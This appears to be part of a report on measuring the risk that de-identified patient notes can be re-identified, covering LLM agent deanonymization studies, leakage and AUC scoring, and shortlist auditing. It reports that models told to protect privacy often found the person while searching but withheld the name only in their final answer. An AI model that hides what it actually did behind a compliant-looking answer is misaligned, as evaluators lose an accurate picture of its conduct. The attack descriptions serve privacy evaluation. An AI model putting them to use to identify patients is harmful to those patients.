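Here m is the share of people who have a match to find. Among people with a match, T is the share the attacker identifies correctly and W is the share for whom the attacker names the wrong person. Among people without a match, F is the share for whom the attacker names anyone. Suppose T is 50% and both W and F are 2%. If everyone has a match, 96% of the attacker's answers are right. If only 100 of 10,000 patients have a match, the attacker gives 50 right answers and 200 wrong ones (2 for patients with a match and 198 for patients without), so precision falls to 20%.

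An attacker can partly compensate for the lack of public information about most patients by answering only when very confident. On Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method could identify about 9% of the people who had one, with 90% of its answers correct. The lack of public information therefore protects most patients, but it may not protect someone who has written about their illness online or appeared in a newspaper story.

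The closest case to a release of de-identified notes is a set of partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 interviews and judged that they had correctly identified 9 people, although nobody could confirm the matches. These scientists were easy targets because they had described research they had also published. A patient described in a published case report might be in a similar position.

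Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, dealt with the lack of confirmed identities by generating 822 synthetic interviews based on real people. The best models identified the people behind almost half of the interviews. In a sample of interviews that the models had identified, at least one model could still identify 85.3% after named people, places and organisations were masked. These rates overstate the risk for ordinary patients, because everyone in the study had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to a web page.

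The study is more useful for showing that evaluators need to read a model's search results as well as its final answers. When Wen and Li instructed the models to protect privacy, the share of people the models named fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching. An evaluator who read only the final answers would count those people as protected. Running such a test on real notes sends patient details to a search engine, which many hospitals would not allow.

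These newer models are another reason not to treat the results of DIRI or Jiang and colleagues as upper bounds. Both studies used models with roughly 110 to 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and neither model could search the web. Jiang and colleagues expect a larger model with web access to do better, but how much better is unknown. Both studies also used databases that were unusually helpful to an attacker, which pushes their estimates of risk upward. The ICO advises organisations to reassess the risk when new attacks appear, when other data sets become available and before giving access to new recipients.

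### When a failed attack looks like privacy

Even a strong attacker can give a misleading result if the evaluator scores the attack badly. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, November 2026) examines this problem using court judgments, synthetic social media posts, and exam questions that describe invented patients. A language model, called the adversary, read each text and estimated the probability of each possible value of an attribute, such as male or female.

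Their leakage score compares the probability that the adversary gives to the true value after reading the text (p) with the probability it gave before (p₀):

Leakage = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀), with negative results counted as zero

Suppose the patient is a woman and the adversary starts at 50%.

| Text | Probability of "female" after reading | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| "She lives with her husband" | 95% | 0.90 |
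| "[MASK] lives with [MASK] [MASK]" | 50% | 0 |
| "He lives with his wife" | 5% | 0 |

The masked and swapped versions get the same perfect score, but anyone who knows that the system always swaps the sexes can recover the original by swapping them back.

Duong and colleagues built a system that did this. On the exam questions, its average leakage was 0.536, the lowest of the eight versions they compared on the same cases. A version that masked the same words scored 0.659. Both averages also include guesses about occupation, and other clues to a patient's sex remained in the text. When the team then told the adversary about the swap and gave it the same text again, the average probability it assigned to the patient's true sex rose from 25.2% to 76.9%.

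Counting the adversary's correct guesses would not have revealed the problem either, because the swapped text made most of them wrong. AUC revealed it. Here, AUC is the chance that the adversary assigns a higher probability of being male to a randomly chosen male patient than to a randomly chosen female patient. A value of 0.5 means the text gives no usable information. The swapped text had an AUC of 0.18, which is as informative as 0.82 because an attacker can reverse every answer. Ranked by distance from 0.5, the system was sixth of the eight.

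Some de-identification systems replace identifiers according to a rule, such as shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. An adversary that takes the shifted dates at face value will get every one wrong, but an adversary that knows the rule needs only one true date to recover the rest. Evaluators should therefore tell the adversary how the system works.

#### How much the choice of adversary matters

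Duong and colleagues also compared pairs of de-identified texts, using three families of language model as the adversary. For each pair, they judged either that one text leaked less or that the difference was too uncertain to call. Changing the adversary altered 124 of 504 verdicts, but only 5 of those changes reversed which text leaked less. In the other 119, a clear difference became uncertain or an uncertain one became clear.

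A large difference between two systems is therefore likely to favor the same system under another adversary, but a small one may not. On the court judgments, the difference between masking certain words and rewriting them was +0.022, −0.023 and +0.042 under the three adversaries, and each was statistically clear. A hospital that tested against only one adversary could have confidently preferred either method, depending on the adversary. The result concerns comparisons between systems and doesn't show that attack success rates are stable across adversaries.

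The adversary sometimes answered about the wrong person. In court judgments that had already been de-identified, its AUC for sex was 0.98 for the first person named but 0.32 for everyone else, because it tended to assign the first person's sex to the others. Pooling the two groups gave 0.53, which makes the text look almost perfectly private even though it clearly revealed the first person's sex. Clinical notes that mention relatives could cause the same mistake, so evaluators should report results for patients and other people separately.

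These experiments concern how to score an attack, not how often patients are identified. Most of the tests were about patients' sex, which Safe Harbor allows to remain in de-identified text, and none tried to identify a real person.

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes how to use a simulated identification attack to decide how to handle each note. The attacker uses language models to extract clues from a clinical summary and ranks the people in a database of profiles. The method produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist for a note has only three people, the hospital can withhold the note or remove more from it. Requiring at least 11 people on the shortlist would roughly correspond to the 0.09 limit.

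A shortlist of only a few patients is good evidence that a note needs more work, but a long one is harder to interpret because a stronger attacker or a more detailed database might shorten it. Guarantees of this kind usually hold on average over many notes, so the shortlists could be less reliable for patients with unusual histories, who are often the easiest to identify.
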